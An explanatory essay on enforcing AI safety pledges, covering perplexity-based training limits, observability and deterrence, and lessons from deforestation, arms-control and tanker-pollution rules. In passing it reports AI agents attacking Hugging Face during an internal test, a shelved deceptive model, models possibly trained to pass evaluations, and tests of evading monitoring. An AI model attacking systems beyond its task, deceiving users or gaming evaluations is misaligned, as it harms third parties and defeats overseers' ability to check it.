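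Suppose a text has four tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼. The surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, so the average is 1.5 bits and the perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A better model, with a lower perplexity, gives every token a probability of ½. Its average surprisal is 1 bit and its perplexity is 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens each time.

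OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's central proposal that developers commit to limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

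Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. So far the proposal includes a unit of measurement but none of the other parts of a verifiable pledge.

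The unit needs more work because companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its surprisal is 4 bits per token. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4, the word has the same probability, but the average is 2 bits per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Measuring surprisal per character would solve this. The choice of test text also matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits it kept only a small amount of text out of training.

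### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, using scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models.

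| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game, since a company could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be even easier to game, but agrees that deliberately worsening a score on a known text would be trivial.

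Kaplan was also concerned that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss, using 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point rise for the best public models overall (95% range 35% to 75%). If the same pattern held at the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't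 improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

The measure still has some use despite this serious weakness. Kaplan would keep publishing loss and add a capability score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes further figures, including how a company divides its computing power. Outsiders can't calculate most of these, so Kaplan wants embedded auditors to verify them.

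### Perplexity and the tonne

The tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent is a common unit because countries agreed on conversion factors, which are partly a convention. AI developers could similarly agree on a test text and a way of counting, but they haven't yet. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data in their own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable.

Tonnes emitted by different power stations can also be added together, so a country can set a limit for the total. Adding the perplexities of two models doesn't give a meaningful total, so a limit has to apply to each model separately, and a company could train any number of models just short of it. A company can also meet a limit on pretraining alone by shifting work to other stages of development, just as it can meet an emissions target that leaves out scope 3 by shifting emissions into that category.

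Harm is also harder to predict from the measurement. Climate scientists can estimate the warming from an extra tonne of methane, but nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, according to a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins.

Anyone who has a pretrained model can measure its perplexity, as Ivanov did with public models. The leading companies keep their pretrained models private and release only the finished product, so an evaluator would have to test the model on fresh text inside the company. This test could establish whether the company had crossed the limit. Pachocki's proposal would also require someone to decide whether the company had reached the monitoring milestone that allows it to continue. His example of a milestone is a successor to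 today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, and perplexity can't show whether a new method works.

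## Whether low observability makes AI commitments harder to enforce

Commitments that are hard to observe can still be enforced, but deterring a breach takes a heavier penalty. In the deterrence inequality, the penalty has to be at least *g* ÷ (*p* − *q*). If a breach gains the pledger 10 and *p* − *q* is 0.45, a penalty of about 22 is enough. If outsiders see so little that *p* − *q* is 0.05, the penalty has to be 200. For most AI safety pledges today, *p* − *q* is at the low end, and whether it has to stay there is an open question.

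### The eight cases compared

| Case | Standard | Observation | Attribution | Judgement of breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Amazon pledge | No clearing by 2030, backed by limits on each property | Satellites, often within days | Good where the land register is accurate | Environmental agency | Embargo, when the government chooses to impose it |
| Deforestation in supply chains | One cut-off date in EU law, many in company policies | Good for pasture and soy, poor for tree crops | Weak beyond the direct supplier | EU national authorities, from 30 December 2026 | Seized goods and large fines, none so far |
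| National climate targets | Usually a percentage cut | Governments' own calculations, with air measurements for some gases | Easy | Nobody | None |
| Company emissions targets | The company's own, often revised | The company's own figures, sometimes with assurance | Easy | Nobody, until the SBTi's new standard | Loss of an endorsement |
| Seoul commitments | The company's own framework | Published documents and released models | Easy | Nobody | None |
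| Embedded evaluators | The company's framework and the terms of access | Deep, but by invitation | Easy | The evaluator's opinion | Bad publicity |
| AI safety laws | Mostly the company's own framework | Subpoenas, employees' reports and, in the EU, official tests | Easy | California's attorney general and courts, European Commission | Up to $1 million per violation in California, 3% of turnover in the EU |
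| Proposed limits on computing power or perplexity | A number, once developers or governments agree on one | Rough from outside for computing power, only from inside for perplexity | Easy, except where companies share chips | Nobody yet | None yet |

Outsiders can check a country's emissions far better than a developer's safety tests, but this has not made national climate targets enforceable. Missing a target carries no more of a penalty than breaking the Seoul commitments. Of the eight cases, only the Amazon has a record of all five links working together, and its good years differed from its bad ones mainly in the use of penalties.

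A Seoul signatory made promises about its own models, so proof of a breach also identifies who is responsible, and nobody has to trace a supply chain. This makes AI commitments easier to enforce. They are harder to enforce in another respect, because even under California's law the company writes most of the standard that the attorney general would hold it to.

### Why the difficulty may be structural

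Deforestation and emissions can be measured every year, but the disasters that AI pledges are meant to prevent may never have happened. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing one each year and a careful developer has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, about 90% of careless developers would have a clean record, compared with 99% of careful ones. Ten years without a disaster therefore multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by only about 1.1. Because the record reveals so little, outsiders have to judge the developer's conduct, which takes place in private and under rules the developer wrote.

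*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of why states keep treaties, describes a Cold War case in which compliance was hard to observe from outside. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as the US Congress read it, banned tests of components for a missile defence in space. The Reagan administration wanted to develop such a defence, so it set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each planned test against detailed internal rules. When the unit approved a test, the reason was usually that the device had too little power or some other limit that outsiders couldn't necessarily observe. The rules were classified, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes think the unit was conscientious, but doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

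AI developers publish their safety frameworks, but when a developer finds that its own model is below a threshold it set, outsiders often have to accept the finding without seeing the evidence.

### When openness costs too much

A developer could settle many of these doubts by letting outsiders see everything, but doing so has drawbacks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines these drawbacks for rival states. Two states that could both save money by limiting their weapons usually fail to agree. It argues that admitting inspectors could dispel the fear of secret cheating, which is the common explanation for this failure, but that the inspectors would then learn too much. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also finds out how to attack it.

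In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements: inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, and they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds before anyone can react, and τ is the chance that inspectors notice an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, *G* is what it gains from successful arming, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 2. The right side is 6, so τ must be at least 0.5. If the state can safely permit only inspections that would catch 40% of attempts, the two sides can't reach a deal, even though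 both would gain from one.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the need for military secrecy blocks agreement. They prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

How much harder low observability makes enforcement depends on what inspectors have to look at. Making fissile material for nuclear weapons takes a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Turning it into a weapon is a small, quick job that could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991, even though it suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it thought the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam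 Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

By this reasoning, training a very large model is like making fissile material, because it needs a big site that satellites can find. Checking how carefully a company tests its models is more like looking for a weapons workshop. A test looks much like ordinary use, and its records are kept alongside training methods that competitors want. Anthropic removed the evidence that METR had found most informative because competitors could use it. The overlap with ordinary business also creates a problem for governments, which want to restrain dangerous uses of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this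 as a dilemma for arms control in general.

However, in the model, the inspecting state is also a rival of the state it inspects. METR doesn't sell AI models, so it gains much less than a competitor would from what it learns at Anthropic. Leaks are still possible, particularly if an evaluator later takes a job at another developer. But the trade-off should be mild enough to allow quite deep access when the inspector doesn't compete with the company. It is much more severe between the United States and China, and somewhere in between for a government that inspects domestic companies while buying AI for its armed forces.

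### Reasons to think outsiders could see more

There are also few companies to watch. Brazil's environmental agency has 750 inspectors for a country with millions of farms. Twenty companies have made the Seoul commitments, and six signed the White House accord. If each of those six had an evaluation team as large as METR's at Anthropic, the teams would total 36 people. This advantage may shrink, since some strong models now take less computing power to train than outsiders expected, and more companies could start developing them.

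The harm a model causes is not always easy to attribute, even though a company's conduct is. The Philadelphia police could not have linked the false tip to Claude without Anthropic's logs, and once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it.

Governments have plenty of leverage over AI developers if they want to use it, because developers need chips, electricity and customers. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can cut off a developer's access to customers.

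Finally, observability depends partly on the monitoring and access that people set up. Brazil surveyed the Amazon by satellite for 16 years before it had an alert system, and it took another 12 years to issue remote embargoes. Outside evaluators did not have access comparable to an employee's at a leading AI developer until this autumn. Negotiators can also change what has to be observed, as governments did to deal with oil pollution from ships.

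### Two rules for the same tankers

After a tanker delivered its oil, some stuck to the walls of its tanks. Crews washed the tanks with seawater, filled some of them with more seawater as ballast and later pumped the oily mixture overboard. By the 1970s this was putting an estimated million tons of oil into the sea each year. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares two international rules meant to stop it, which applied to the same countries and industry over the same period.

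One rule, from 1978, limited what a tanker could discharge on the voyage after a delivery to one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity. By the figures in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995), an average tanker had about 400 tons of oil left in its tanks and could discharge less than 7 tons under this limit. Crews could comply without new equipment by collecting the mixture of oil and water in one tank, draining off the water and loading the next cargo on top of the oil. Governments had adopted the limit unanimously, and oil companies supported it.

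The other rule required equipment. Large tankers built from 1980 needed segregated ballast tanks, which never hold oil. Those built after 1982 also needed a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older tankers needed only one of the two. Most shipping states objected. Segregated tanks took up cargo space and added about $1,500 to the cost of a voyage, with no benefit to the owner. One analyst predicted "negligible" compliance.

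| | Discharge limit | Required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Support when adopted | Unanimous | Opposed by several powerful shipping states |
| Chances to break the rule in a tanker's life | About 300, at ten voyages a year for 30 years | One |
| Who would know | The crew | The shipyard, the insurer and the society that certifies the ship |
| Where inspectors could check | At sea, or in ports that export oil | Any port |
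| Compliance | Discharges of 3 to 30 times the limit in surveys from the 1970s | 94% to 98% of large tankers by the end of 1991 |

The surveys ended in 1977, a year before the limit became binding, so they show how far tankers were from meeting it, not how many later broke the law. The later evidence is similar but weaker. Two scientific studies assumed that half the fleet was violating the limit in 1981 and 15% to 20% in 1989.

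A patrol aircraft that found an oil slick often couldn't tell which ship had left it. Mitchell calls these "passive voice" violations, because officials could say only that a violation had been committed. Inspectors could also look for suspiciously clean tanks when a ship arrived to load, but ships loaded in oil-exporting countries, whose governments mostly didn't care. The equipment rule let countries that did care inspect tankers arriving to deliver oil and detain any that lacked the equipment. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, as much as segregated tanks added to the cost of 13 voyages.

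The adoption of crude-washing systems is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because the systems saved owners about $9,000 a voyage. Segregated tanks are stronger evidence, because 98% of the tankers required to have them did, even though they saved owners nothing. The United States had threatened to require the tanks on its own, which helps explain why other governments agreed to the rule. But the country took less than 20% of the world's oil imports, so owners responding only to American pressure could have fitted the tanks on just enough ships to serve that market.

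Mitchell accepts that the equipment may have cost more than the cleaner water was worth. Installed equipment is also useless if the crew bypasses it. Riviera's *A pattern of oily water separator tampering across USCG reports* describes ships where this happened with a different anti-pollution device. In one case, a crew member told the US Coast Guard that someone had altered the pipes to send oily waste overboard.

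### A Seoul commitment in tanker form

The fourth Seoul commitment, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't contain, would be easier for inspectors to check if it read:

> A developer will not let more than 100 people use a new model, inside or outside the company, until an approved evaluator has tested that exact version and published a dated certificate. Cloud companies will not run the model for customers unless it has this certificate.

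A developer that makes five such releases a year would have five chances to break this rule, whereas the original depends on ongoing private judgements about risk. A digital fingerprint would show whether the model in use is the certified one. The cloud company would know before the release if the certificate was missing, as a shipyard knows when a ship lacks the required tanks, and a regulator could order the company to stop running the model. This works less well for a developer such as Google that runs its own data centres, because no separate company would be checking for the certificate.

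The rewritten promise loses much of the original aim. Segregated tanks kept oil out of the ballast water whatever the captain intended, but a test only prevents harm if somebody acts on the result. The certificate could require a pass mark, but then someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and companies might train their models to pass the test. The rewritten promise also drops most of the commitment not to *develop* a dangerous model, since the evaluator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before a model would have received a certificate under this rule.

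A measurable rule can fail despite perfect compliance if it is too lax. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Security would suit a tanker-style rule better, one that requires equipment inspectors can check. For example, the rule could require a developer to keep any unreleased model behind a device that limits outgoing data to one megabit per second. A thief would then need about 185 days to copy a two-terabyte file of weights. Inspectors could check the device, and it would make theft harder even if the staff were careless. But the limit would be too low for a model that serves millions of customers, so it could protect only models that the company isn't selling.

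### Breaches in plain sight

Breaches that everyone can see often have no consequences for pledgers, which suggests that low observability is not the main obstacle to enforcement. The deadline for publishing a safety framework was the easiest Seoul commitment to check, yet six signatories still had no published framework more than a year later, with no evident consequences. In the other fields, clearing in the Amazon rose between 2019 and 2022 even though the same satellites were monitoring it, about seven in eight methane alerts go unanswered, and hundreds of companies dropped their emissions targets for 2020 with almost no reaction.

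These cases count against the structural argument, because secrecy did not contribute to the pledges' failure. They count equally against the expectation that better monitoring will fix AI pledges. Governments can also take away the legal force of good evidence, as Brazil's bill PL 2564/2025 would do for satellite images.

Once a penalty exists, observation matters a great deal, but so does the size of the penalty. In the cloud-cover study, deforestation was higher after years when inspectors received fewer alerts, although the law hadn't changed. The hypothetical developer that skipped a safety test would change its decision if the chance of the EU's maximum fine rose from 2% to 4%, but not if the chance of California's rose from 2% to 100%.

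At present, weak penalties are the main obstacle to enforcing the Seoul commitments and California's law. Better observation could soon matter most for the EU's rules, if the Commission is willing to impose large fines.

### Misunderstanding or temptation

Treaty scholars have debated a similar question for decades. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally mean to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, but find it more useful than assuming that states cheat whenever it benefits them. They attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, a government's lack of the money or skill to comply, or the time new policies take to work. Because sanctions are expensive and hard to organise, Chayes and Chayes put more weight on clearer rules, technical help, openness and discussion.

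Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, reply that good compliance records are misleading because states choose which promises to make. They give the analogy of a school orchestra that rehearses less but plays no more wrong notes because it has switched to easier music. They ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

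Downs and colleagues' model of a trade agreement shows why deeper agreements need stronger penalties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If one breaks the agreement, the other raises its own tariffs for a while. Two periods of this punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but deeper cuts need longer punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Downs and colleagues also doubt that most serious breaches are misunderstandings. For example, an arms treaty of the 1920s limited certain aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones came to nearly 36,000.

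The tanker case fits both accounts. It shows the value of openness, which Chayes and Chayes recommend, but Downs and colleagues point out that the equipment rule also brought the threat of detention. Mitchell's explanation includes both openness and the threat of detention.

For AI, Chayes and Chayes would expect most broken promises to come from vague thresholds and immature tests. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project fits this view, since the company blamed its own "ambiguous" wording. Chayes and Chayes would also expect compliance to improve as evaluators develop better tests, even without fines. Responses to methane alerts rose after the UN made the alerts clearer, which offers some support for this expectation.

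Downs and colleagues would expect companies to keep shallow promises, such as publishing a document, and to abandon deep ones when they become expensive. The deepest Seoul promise is to hold back a valuable model while competitors carry on. Anthropic's retreat from its implied promise to pause seems to fit this prediction, since the company partly blamed competitors. But it also cited ambiguity and lack of capacity, two of the explanations that Chayes and Chayes give, so the episode can't settle the dispute.

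A better test would be a model that clearly crosses a well-defined threshold and would earn its developer a lot of money. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. It slightly supports Chayes and Chayes's view, because no law required the decision. However, OpenAI released a successor within weeks, and a deceptive product might have driven customers away, so keeping the promise may have cost the company little.

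Downs and colleagues seem more likely to be right about the promise to hold back a model, because the gain from breaking it grows with the model's value and nothing in the Seoul text increases to offset that gain. They suggest that a smaller group might agree on deeper commitments and enforce them. The White House accord covers a small group but has no penalties.

Clearer rules would still have to come first. Chayes and Chayes report a suspicion that the Soviet Union built radars in doubtful locations to test the American reaction, and that American silence encouraged it to build one where the treaty plainly prohibited it. An ambiguous threshold encourages the same kind of testing, but punishing companies for crossing it would also hit those that had read it differently in good faith.

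### What policy could change

| Obstacle | What is inherent | What policy could change |
|---|---|---|
| No record of outcomes | The worst disasters are too rare to count | Companies could have to report near misses, including those during tests |
| Standards written by the company | Nobody yet knows exactly where the danger begins | An outside body could choose the tests and approve any change to a threshold |
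| Conduct in private | Outsiders need access to see it | Laws could require dated records and give inspectors a right to read them |
| Commercial secrets | Competitors would exploit what they learned | Inspectors could come from bodies that don't build models, with a waiting period before they join one that does |
| Military secrets | Rival governments would exploit what they learned | Agreements could cover only what each side can check from a distance or at a few sites |
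| No judge or penalty | Nothing | Legislatures could appoint the judge and set the fine |

Policy can do least about the difficulty of interpreting the evidence. Even with its access to Anthropic, METR couldn't be sure whether the models had crossed a threshold. Suppose a regulator correctly fines 70% of companies whose models are over a threshold but wrongly fines 30% of those whose models are under it. If the fine is $600 million, a company that complied would expect to lose $180 million. A regulator is much less likely to be wrong about a missing certificate or a false test record. A legislature could therefore set its heaviest fines for those offences, and respond to disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold by requiring more tests or temporarily limiting who can use the model.
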